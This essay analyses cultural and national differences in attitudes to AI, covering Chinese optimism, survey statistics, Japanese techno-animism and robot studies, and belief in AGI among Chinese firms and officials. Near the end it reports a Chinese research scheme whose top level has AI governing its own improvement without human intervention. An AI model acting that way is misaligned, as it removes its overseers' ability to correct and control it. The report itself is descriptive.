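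News coverage is a more specific explanation. Brauner and colleagues summarise research which found that Chinese media present AI as innovative and promising, while German media are more cautious and discuss privacy and fakes. In a 2019 study of Chinese media users, media use was related to how beneficial people thought AI was, but not to how risky they thought it was. The relationship was weaker among people who found AI relevant to their own lives. Both results would be expected if a controlled press reported mainly good news about AI and people with their own experience of it relied less on the press. But people who already like AI may also read more about it.

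Comparing China with Taiwan helps separate politics from culture, because the two share a written language and much of their heritage, but Taiwan has free elections and a free press. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in both places were about equally hopeful that AI would help with existential threats, but people in Taiwan were more worried that it could become one. If politics explains the difference, China's political system seems to reduce fear, or people's willingness to express it, rather than create hope. But this is only one comparison, and people in Taiwan had a special reason to feel threatened in a survey about military AI.

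### The last bus

An article in Asterisk argues that much of what looks like Chinese enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. In the 1990s the government exposed state factories to competition, and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Their employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools, so they lost far more than their wages. Over roughly the same period, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold.

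Officials described these changes as inevitable, and many people concluded that anyone who suffered had failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that if you miss this opportunity, there won't be another. Asterisk's examples are a craze for learning English around 2000, a later rush into programming, and now AI. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw.

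Xu describes a similar fear on a national scale. Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers plundered China in the 19th century because it was slow to industrialise. They also learn a saying adapted from Stalin, that the backward get beaten. This leads many people to share Silicon Valley's belief that nobody can stop the technology, which they can hold without expecting superintelligence.

Asterisk's argument is strongest in its criticism of the polls. Someone who says that AI has more benefits than drawbacks might like it, or might only fear missing out if they refuse it. A pollster could tell these people apart by asking whether they would still want AI if nobody else had it. Comparing regions would also help. If rising living standards explain Chinese optimism, people in the Pearl River Delta should be more hopeful than people in the north-east. If fear of missing out explains it,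 people in both regions should be in a hurry to adopt AI.

The argument is less useful for explaining who is optimistic. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which surveyed 31,960 people in 33 markets, found that Generation Z was among the most anxious groups about AI in the United States but far less anxious in China. Most Chinese people of that age can't remember the layoffs, although Asterisk says the fear has since spread across society. Indonesians didn't live through the same history, yet they were about as excited as the Chinese in 2025. The last bus may therefore describe how optimism feels in China better than it explains why optimism is common in Asia.

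### Age, sex and worldview

People in the same country also disagree about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 20-country survey in which personal characteristics were the main explanation for people's views. Men, younger people and more educated people were more positive.

In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a different explanation for such disagreements, the cultural theory of risk. It holds that people pay most attention to dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. An egalitarian who distrusts big companies will readily believe that their technology is dangerous, while someone who values free markets will worry more about regulation. On this theory, an American egalitarian might have more in common with a German one than with a libertarian neighbour.

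Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied the theory to a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults from August 2024. They used nine questions about AI, including six about specific dangers such as job loss and misuse of personal data, to sort people into four groups:

| Group | Share | Typical answer about the dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
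| Concerned pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate sceptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with the least concern overall |

Men had about twice the odds that women had of being in the least concerned group rather than among the pragmatists. People over 65 were less likely than those aged 30–49 to be in either the most or the least concerned group, and education made little difference. Even together, age, sex, education, income, race, region and politics only weakly predicted a person's group.

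Rafe and colleagues think worldviews explain more. They note that the people most alarmed about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and drivers' phone use as bigger problems in their area, and take this as support for Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory. The support is weak because the theory predicts that people are selective about what they fear, whereas these people worried more about everything. An anxious temperament or a habit of choosing the strongest answer would produce the same pattern. The survey also didn't measure anyone's worldview. A better test would ask people what kind of society they want. Flanders and Nungsari cite a study that came closer to doing this and found that egalitarianism and individualism influenced attitudes to AI.

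### How much of the variation is between countries

Two countries can have clearly different averages even though most of their people hold similar views. Take the nine-country survey's statement that unchecked AI could pose an existential threat. Americans averaged 5.59 and Chinese respondents 4.89, and the standard deviation in China was 1.67. Assume that answers in both countries follow a bell curve with that spread. The gap is then

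(5.59 − 4.89) / 1.67 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations

If you picked one American and one Chinese respondent at random, the American would be the more worried of the two about 62% of the time. With no gap at all, it would be 50%. With equal numbers from each country, each national average is 0.35 points from the joint average, so the share of the variation that lies between the countries is

0.35² / (0.35² + 1.67²) ≈ 4%

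The other 96% is disagreement among Americans and among Chinese people.

This is why it is risky to draw conclusions about individuals from national averages, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants themselves were less likely to be literate. They had settled in states where other people could read. Similarly, Kiss and Rosa-García's results don't show that people who dislike democracy like AI.

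Flanders and Nungsari found that within every country, people who were optimistic about science tended to think better of AI. Yet the group of countries with the most favourable average view of AI wasn't especially optimistic about science. Something else must make people in those countries favourable, and comparing these averages couldn't have revealed the role of science optimism.

They also sorted respondents into 11 types according to their values, ignoring nationality and attitudes to AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the types, so a person's type can account for less than 2% of the variation in those views. Secular reasoning was associated with a favourable view of AI in one type and possibly with an unfavourable view in another.

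Multilevel models are the best way to measure how much countries matter, because they separate differences between countries from differences between the people in them. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* used one, and its figures imply that only about 1% of the variation in whether people reacted positively or neutrally to ChatGPT came from differences between countries. But these people may have been unusually alike, since they had all chosen to discuss the same new product.

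Other studies give higher figures. In the study by Ge and colleagues, cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in how important people thought it was to control AI, 17% in how important they thought it was to feel connected to it, and 33% in how much they wanted AI to have qualities such as autonomy and emotions. Groups may therefore differ more in what they want AI to be like than in how much they worry about it. But Ge and colleagues chose groups they expected to differ, so the percentages are higher than they would be in a sample of the whole world.

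Surveys with representative samples confirm the national differences. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) questioned 500 people in each country and found that fears about AI doing jobs such as judge, doctor or religious worker varied systematically across cultures.

The strongest evidence that countries matter comes from teachers. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 278,383 teachers and describes the differences between countries as large relative to those within countries. Teachers in Vietnam, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan saw many benefits and few risks. Those in the United States and Australia saw many of both, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw fewer benefits and many risks.

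Everyone surveyed was a teacher, so profession can't explain the differences between countries. Tao and colleagues also averaged each teacher's answers to five questions about benefits and, separately, to five about risks. Averaging removes some of the random noise in single answers, which otherwise counts as disagreement within a country, so figures like 4% probably understate how much nationality matters. However, the questions were about AI in schools, so teachers in different countries may disagree partly because their countries have different rules and policies for schools.

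## Japan and the theory that religion makes machines welcome

The best-known cultural explanation of how people feel about machines is religious, and its usual example is Japan. According to this theory, Japanese people welcome robots because Shinto and Buddhism teach that objects can have a spirit, while Westerners fear robots because Judaism and Christianity set people apart from everything else. If the theory is right, the fear of a machine takeover comes partly from Judaism and Christianity, and people raised in other traditions should feel it less.

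### Techno-animism

Supporters call the Japanese attitude techno-animism. In *日本人とロボット* (2021), the philosopher Kureha traces the idea to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao at a design congress in Kyoto. Umesao said the gods who once lived in plants and insects now lived in buildings, machines and tools as well. His evidence was that Japanese people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their televisions. Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, coined the name ten years later.

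The argument starts from the Shinto belief that spirits can inhabit mountains and trees, and by extension the things people make. Many Buddhists also believe that everything shares the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. People who grow up with these ideas supposedly draw no sharp line between a person and a machine, so a robot that looks human doesn't threaten their sense of what a person is, and they can accept it as a companion.

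The roboticist Masahiro Mori gave the Buddhist version in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). According to *The Metaphysical Can Opener* (2020), an essay by Frederik Schodt, Mori came to Buddhism through engineering, because building robots meant understanding how each part of the body relates to the whole and to the universe. *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism* reports that he even thought it possible to recognise Buddhahood in a robot. Osamu Tezuka, who drew the robot hero Astro Boy, said that robots met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance" in Japan, according to MIT Media Lab's *why westerners fear robots and the japanese do not*.

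In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) set out the matching argument about the West. In Genesis, God makes people in his own image, so anyone who makes a humanlike machine usurps God's role. In Western stories, such makers tend to suffer for it. The golem runs amok, Frankenstein's creature kills its maker's brother and bride, and Čapek's robots wipe out humanity.

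Mori fits the theory awkwardly, though, because the most famous account of unease about humanlike robots is Japanese and comes from him. In 1970 he proposed what English speakers call the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become more appealing as they become more humanlike, until they are so nearly human that they seem eerie.

### Spirit in objects

Some evidence suggests that Japanese people are more willing to say that objects have souls. Kureha cites two surveys in which Japanese students were more likely to say so than British and Irish or American students. In an experiment reported in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022), 202 Japanese and 201 American participants used an 11-point scale to rate how far robots have a soul. The Japanese average of 2.93 was much higher than the American average of 0.71, but it was still near the "not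 at all" end of the scale.

In a larger study, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), Ikari, Sato and colleagues questioned 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States. They asked, for example, whether people become attached to things as they do to people, and whether the ocean has consciousness. Average answers were almost the same in the two countries, which suggests that treating objects as if they were alive is not especially Japanese. The study doesn't show that Americans are as animistic in the religious sense, because the researchers left out questions about divinity in nature that were so close to Shinto.

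People can also believe that an object has a spirit without being friendly to it. Japanese folklore has stories of *tsukumogami*, old tools that acquire spirits and sometimes take revenge on people. Kureha points out that someone who hits a faulty television is treating it like a living thing, but not kindly. Kureha doubts that the Japanese had an ancient harmony with nature, which Okuno thought they now extended to machines. Japan cut down so much forest in the early modern period that its rulers and villages had to restrict logging for practical reasons.

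### Do Japanese people like robots more?

The first large comparison contradicted the stereotype. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people in seven countries the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, on which people rate 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", from 1 to 5. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online groups for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The table omits Mexico, which had only 21 participants. Higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

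| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |

The American participants were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' effect on society, although chance could explain their lead over the Japanese. The Japanese were the most negative about robots and emotions, where techno-animism should do the most to make people accept robots. China is also a problem for the theory. It shares much of Japan's Buddhist heritage, but its participants were less comfortable interacting with robots than those from the United States, a more Christian country. The sample was far from representative, but Aibo fans made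 up about 60% of both the Japanese and the American participants, so their presence can't explain why the Japanese weren't more positive than the Americans.

People might also say they like robots because they think Japanese people are supposed to. MacDorman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures using two keys. If someone is faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do, they probably associate robots with weapons. The score, *D*, is the difference between the average response times divided by their standard deviation.

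The participants were staff at Osaka University and Indiana University. Since 95% of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men. On a scale from −5 to +5, those in Osaka reported feeling slightly warmer towards robots (0.94 against 0.42). But on the implicit test, men in both countries associated pleasant words with humans more than with robots, and to the same degree (*D* = −0.40). Both groups also associated robots with weapons, the Americans somewhat more strongly (0.23 against 0.15). Implicit tests can pick up associations from films and news that people don't endorse, so they don't measure people's beliefs. Even so, the difference would probably be bigger if Japanese culture made robots feel much less alien.

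### Robots that look human

Techno-animism does better on a narrower claim, that Japanese people mind less when a robot resembles a person. Castelo and Sarvary ran three online experiments in which people saw a picture and rated how creepy and unnerving it would be to interact with the robot. They reversed the ratings to get a score for comfort from 0 to 10:

| Experiment | Picture | Americans | Japanese |
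|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo, which hardly looks human | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri, which looks slightly human | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine, which looks very human | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | A woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | The same woman, labelled as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper, described as lacking emotions | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| 3 | Pepper, described as having emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

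The Japanese participants were less comfortable than the Americans with the simpler robots, so they weren't fonder of machines in general. The second experiment is the most revealing because it changed only the label. Calling the woman a robot lowered Americans' comfort by 3.7 points and Japanese participants' comfort by 1.7. The distinction between person and machine evidently mattered to both groups, but about twice as much to the Americans.

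Part of this could come from how people use rating scales. The Japanese averages all lie between 5.0 and 7.4, while the American ones range from 3.3 to 8.4. If Japanese participants avoid extreme answers, every difference between pictures will look smaller in Japan. This can't explain the third experiment, where giving Pepper emotions made Americans less comfortable and Japanese participants more comfortable. But the Japanese increase was barely statistically significant, and it conflicts with the unease about emotional robots that Bartneck and colleagues found. Kureha also cites a 2017 study in which Americans felt more at ease with humanlike robots than Japanese people did.

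### Measuring religion directly

Comparing Japan with America can't show that religion affects how people feel about robots, because the countries differ in many other ways. A better test is whether more religious or more animistic people within each country feel differently about them.

Ikari and colleagues compared Japanese and American participants on what they call moral care. Participants rated 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot, for example by shooting at it with a pellet gun. Japanese participants found the mistreatment less acceptable by 0.54 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. General sympathy doesn't explain the difference, since the Americans scored higher on a measure of concern for others.

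People who were one standard deviation more animistic scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care in Japan and 0.06 lower in the United States. Stronger religious belief went with slightly more care in Japan and slightly less in the United States, as the theory predicts, but these associations disappeared once the researchers accounted for animism and for the belief that humans are the centre of the world.

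These results support part of the theory, but animism can't explain the gap between the countries in the usual way. If it did, the gap it accounted for would be roughly

effect of animism × difference in average animism = 0.19 × 0 = 0

because the averages were the same. Ikari and colleagues give more weight to human-centredness, which was more common in America and had its strongest effect there (−0.22). The Western half of the theory therefore has better support here than the Japanese half. Objecting to cruelty is not the same as wanting a robot at home, though.

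A comparison with Britain gives less support to the theory's claim about the West. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, surveyed 100 people in each country in 2014. The British were more negative about humanoid robots, but they were no more likely to call them blasphemous or to think that people shouldn't study the technology. Religious commitment was unrelated to any of the attitudes measured. The question about religion was crude, and Britain is fairly secular, so devout Americans might have answered differently.

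Two other studies make religion look like a weak explanation. *My Boss the Computer* (2021) found that more religious Buddhist students were more anxious about companies using AI to manage staff, whereas the theory predicts less anxiety. Lee and Sabanovic (2014) concluded that cultural differences in attitudes to robots can't be explained by religious belief or media exposure alone, and depend more on specific social norms.

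### What industry and the state did

The rival explanation is that Japanese companies and governments promoted robots because they needed them. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (University of California Press, 2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that robots "mirror and embody state and corporate ideologies and priorities", a passage quoted by The Japan Society. Her examples include Innovation 25, a 2007 government programme that described family life with household robots in 2025. The book also says that publicity videos falsely portrayed real robots as being as agile as fictional ones.

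The economic history fits this account. MacDorman and colleagues report that by 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. Large Japanese firms usually retrained workers whose jobs they automated, so workers had less reason to object. As the population aged, officials also saw robots as a way to care for old people without admitting many foreign workers. Robertson sees a similar preference for robots over foreigners in the treatment of Paro, a robot seal used in therapy. The city of Nanto entered Paro in a family register, which foreign residents can't have unless they become citizens.

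Techno-animism may itself have been part of the promotion. Umesao introduced it to an audience of industrial designers, and a 1985 guidebook he edited explained it to foreigners. When researchers asked Japanese roboticists why their country accepted robots, many mentioned Shinto animism, but according to MacDorman and colleagues, none admitted to believing in it.

Promotion can't explain why Americans who put humans at the centre of the world care less about robots. A government's story may also catch on more easily where it fits older beliefs. But jobs and policy explain Japan's factory robots without involving a belief in spirits.

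### Changes over time

Religious traditions change slowly, so they can't explain attitudes that change quickly. In the Ipsos polls, nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points in a single year, although many Indian laboratories still hold their yearly festival in honour of machines. In Japan, Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, attributes a positive view of AI to the place of robots in everyday life. But Japanese respondents to Ipsos have been reluctant to agree with hopeful statements as well as fearful ones, and the religious theory can explain only their lack of fear.

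Robot studies also suggest that some differences are temporary. In the study published in 2008, men at Osaka University reported 11.8 recent experiences with robots, such as seeing one in a film or touching one, compared with 7.0 for men at Indiana. Ikari and colleagues adapted the same questions for a broader sample and found no difference between the countries. Age can matter within one culture too. In the 2014 survey, Britons in their 20s expected more from humanoid robots than those in their 50s.

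### Robots and superintelligence

Comfort with Kuri is a form of product optimism and doesn't imply a belief that machines will surpass people. Nomura and colleagues came closest to asking about that belief when they tested the statement that humanoid robots will dominate society in the future. They left it out of their final scales because agreement was associated with high expectations of robots as well as with negative feelings and moral unease about them. That mixture of hope and fear resembles technophilosophical enthusiasm.

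The Japanese roboticist Shuro Nakajima has extended the religious theory in a way that bears on superintelligence. In a passage Kureha quotes, Nakajima writes that people who find gods in mountains and rivers aren't disturbed by beings superior to humans. If so, a superintelligence might frighten Japanese people less, but it might also seem less important to them, as one more superior being among many. The arrival of such a machine matters even less in Mori's philosophy, because a robot doesn't need to be smarter than humans to have the Buddha-nature.

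Japanese fiction has its own stories about robots and machine minds. Astro Boy is a friend and protector, and the giant robots of *Gundam* need human pilots. Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell* (1989) is closer to Kurzweil's vision, because a government computer program becomes conscious and merges with a cyborg policewoman to create a new form of life. The title alludes to *The Ghost in the Machine*, a book by the Hungarian-British writer Arthur Koestler, so Shirow had some contact with Western ideas.

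Japan also has organised efforts to build such minds. In 1982 the government began a ten-year project to make "fifth-generation" computers that could reason, though its aims were mainly industrial. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit founded in 2015, promotes research on AGI modelled on the structure of the brain, and hopes for a world where AI lives in harmony with humanity. Like Masayoshi Son, it shows that some people in Japan take AGI very seriously. But it uses the same term and pursues much the same goal as researchers elsewhere, so it looks more like part of an international field than a product of Shinto.

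## Belief in AGI among Chinese companies and officials

Observers disagree about whether China's AI industry believes in AGI. Some think China treats AI as an economic tool. Afra Wang's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* describes an AGI "faith gap" in which Chinese technologists constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese companies compete over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. It describes two AGI enthusiasts, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, as exceptions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

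The other view is that the leading Chinese laboratories have pursued AGI from the start, and that foreigners missed this because they were looking at government policy. The Wire China says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China is "not AGI-pilled". In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says Chinese firms believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most people think, though he admits he is an outlier on this.

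People who believe China is racing to AGI and people who doubt it may both be right, but about different groups in China. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* staged a debate between the two sides. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, above all on government policy, but criticised the question for treating China as a single actor when its founders, officials and investors had different aims.

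### What 通用人工智能 means

Officials' beliefs are hard to judge because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many things but not necessarily as well as a person. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET told Kuo in an interview that they think this problem is exaggerated. Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as "AGI". Hannas and Chang studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. But officials can use a researcher's term without meaning what the researcher meant, so it helps to look at each document.

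| Date | Document | What it does with the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | National AI development plan | Mentions it once, in a line about mathematical models and theories |
| 2023 | Record of a Politburo meeting | Stresses its development |
| 2023 | *People's Daily* article | Contrasts it with specialised AI |
| 2023 | Beijing city measures | Uses it almost as a synonym for AI |
| 2025 | AI+ policy | Leaves it out |
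| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Names it separately from general-purpose large models |

The *People's Daily* article matters because party newspapers often explain what the leadership meant. It could describe either a good chatbot or AGI, although Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, and ChinaTalk's sceptic both take it to show that the Politburo, the party's top leadership, only had versatile software in mind. In the passage Chan translates, general AI is "also known as strong AI", reasons from one case to another as people do, and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" in their survey for human-level AI and superintelligence.

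Spending is better evidence that officials had modest aims. After the Politburo meeting, the industry ministry held a funding round that listed AGI alongside the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, the target for the AGI projects was data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips.

The Five-Year Plan of 2026 is stronger evidence of official interest in AGI. It includes a call to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and then to promote 通用大模型, general-purpose large models. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the plan treats these as two separate things. China already has general-purpose models, so it would be odd to explore pathways toward them. The plan therefore probably means AGI, but that doesn't make AGI a priority. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the plan's executive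 summary doesn't mention AGI.

In September 2026, Donald Trump started calling AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The ministry was probably just being polite.

### What the founders say

The evidence of belief in AGI is strongest for DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. In a 2024 interview he said "Our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation, so the term is not a translator's choice. He gave a much fuller account to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, notes that software transcribed the recording, AI tidied the text, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. The transcript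 is therefore good evidence of Liang's views but less reliable for his exact words.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" to AGI and that its products are by-products. He compared progress to a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and the step in 2026 was agents that carry out tasks. The next step is continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job as an employee does. He expects such a model to be able to do almost everything people can, including developing its own next version. He calls this point a singularity, and he expects robots that do housework and care for old people to follow.

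This is Good's argument in outline, and Liang hired people without a foreign education to pursue it. He said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from abroad, though they could still have read American texts. But he sounds calmer than most Californians who expect a singularity. In a list of his remarks that 余 published, he calls the singularity "gradual". He also told the investors that if AI came to make up a tenth of the world economy, a modest share for machines that can do almost everything, history would discard anyone who tried to keep the profits.

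Liang was speaking to investors he wanted money from, so he had a reason to promise a lot. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was preparing a second round of financing at a valuation of about $71 billion when the transcript leaked. But he also told them that DeepSeek was far from turning fully to making money. He sets prices to recover the cost of servers in ten months, although he thinks customers would pay more, and he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into a first round of more than 50 billion. These choices make it more likely that he means what he says about AGI.

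The state has backed Liang too. A national AI fund joined that first round, and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a report that the state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead it. This would be the semiconductor fund's first public investment in a Chinese language-model company. Liang's devotion to AGI evidently didn't deter officials, though they may just want to own part of a national champion.

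Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said on a podcast that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI is. His co-founder Tang Jie has spoken of research on "superintelligence and superalignment", the latter being OpenAI's word for controlling AI that is smarter than people. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot after his "moonshot" attempt at AGI, which he called "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to Mao's Long March, but Qian reports that others in the Chinese industry widely see MiniMax as purely commercial.

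The grandest statement came from Eddie Wu, the usually reserved chief executive of Alibaba. In a speech in September 2025, he said that AGI now seemed inevitable and was only a beginning. He described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI):

1. AI learns from humans. Models absorb the text people have put online and begin to reason.
2. AI assists humans. Models use tools, write software and carry out long tasks in the digital and physical worlds.
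3. AI surpasses humans. Models learn directly from raw data about the world, retrain themselves and redesign their own architecture, until early forms of ASI emerge.

Wu promised cures for diseases, new sources of energy and even travel between the stars. This is technophilosophical enthusiasm in its hopeful form, and Afra Wang thinks it borrows heavily from Silicon Valley. It also suited Alibaba's business. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, found Wu's delivery sincere but thought the share price explained more, since it jumped on news of growth in Alibaba's cloud business and plans to spend about $50 billion on AI over three years. Wu had made the commercial argument himself earlier in 2025. AGI, he said, would do more than 80% of what people can do, and wages make up half of the world's GDP. If the 80% applied evenly to paid work, the market would be

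0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40% of the world economy. A chief executive who believes that has every reason to pursue AGI, whether or not he thinks it will change the human condition.

### Ren Zhengfei, Gong Ke and the AI+ policy

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China uses AI for practical development, while the US pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Both men are ranking priorities, and neither denies that AGI is possible. Ren also has a commercial reason to favor practical uses, since Huawei sells equipment to companies that deploy AI. Robin Li of Baidu came closer to disbelief in early 2025, when he said that the best AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to get there.

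ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises a more detailed case that the scholar Jiang Yuhao made in the autumn of 2026. Jiang argues that AI has raised productivity among software developers and data-centre operators but hardly anywhere else. He attributes this partly to Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can put into words. Models learn what people can spell out, so they miss much of what a skilled worker knows.

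Government policy reflects similar priorities. AI+ aims to add AI to manufacturing, science, education and health care, much as Internet+ did with the internet from 2015. Chan looks for signs of a secret race to AGI and finds none. Beijing limited imports of Nvidia chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, left data centres to private companies, and encouraged laboratories to give their models away. Its support for giving models away may be changing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports from July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, although laboratory leaders said nobody had pressed them to stop releasing theirs.

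The AI+ policy is weaker evidence of what the laboratories believe. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that interpret the policy creatively to justify research on AGI. If researchers know which words help win funding, their proposals will make them look more focused on practical uses than they are.

### The embodied route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body. Zhang Peng describes a brain that controls hands and feet and learns from what happens when it uses them. The process has four steps:

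1. A multimodal model takes in images and sound as well as text, because language alone says too little about physical surroundings.
2. A world model predicts how those surroundings will respond to an action. A language model predicts the next word, whereas a world model predicts the next state of the world.
3. A robot carries out the action, and its sensors record what really happens.
4. The result goes back into training, and the model changes before the next attempt.

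If *s* is the state of the world at time *t* and *a* is the action, the world model *f* makes the prediction

*ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

and training adjusts *f* to reduce the gap between *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ and what the robot observes. Suppose a robot predicts that a box will rise when it pulls, and the box stays put because it is full of books. The error teaches the model something about weight that it might never have learned from text.

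Eddie Wu gives the main argument for this approach, which is that text contains only what people have already expressed, so a system must learn directly from the world to surpass them. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, goes further, arguing that real intelligence emerges only in something that perceives, acts and learns from the results. These ideas have reached the top of the government. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Local governments pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes similar initiatives in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems as a way towards general AI.

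American laboratories mostly expect recursive self-improvement to happen in software, with AI automating AI research. OpenAI set targets of September 2026 for an AI "research intern" and March 2028 for a fully automated researcher, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI递归自进化* (2026). Such a loop can run on thousands of computers at once and take minutes, but a robot has to wait for physical objects to move. If the embodied theory is right, an intelligence explosion would be slow, and the first country to reach AGI would be less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That may be one reason Chinese researchers seldom describe AGI as a prize for the winner. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, says that once somebody has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly.

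The contrast between the countries is easy to exaggerate. Google DeepMind builds world models too, and Qian says that Chinese researchers have no single agreed path. Liang's path looks American, with AI learning to improve itself first and robots coming after the singularity. He also told investors that world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence and that multimodality is only a component. But Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is moving towards multimodality because the company considers it necessary for AGI. DeepSeek's view may have changed between May and July, or people there may disagree.

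### Recursive self-improvement in 2026

Chinese laboratories were working on self-improvement before they called it that. They didn't need a theory of superintelligence to see that AI could speed up their work. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that trained on records of its own tool use and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian points out that neither organization used the term "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent.

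The term spread during 2026. In June, Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improvement in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At the fifth level, AI would govern its own improvement without human intervention. The paper's title recalls Good's "last invention". The researchers came from leading universities and technology companies, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

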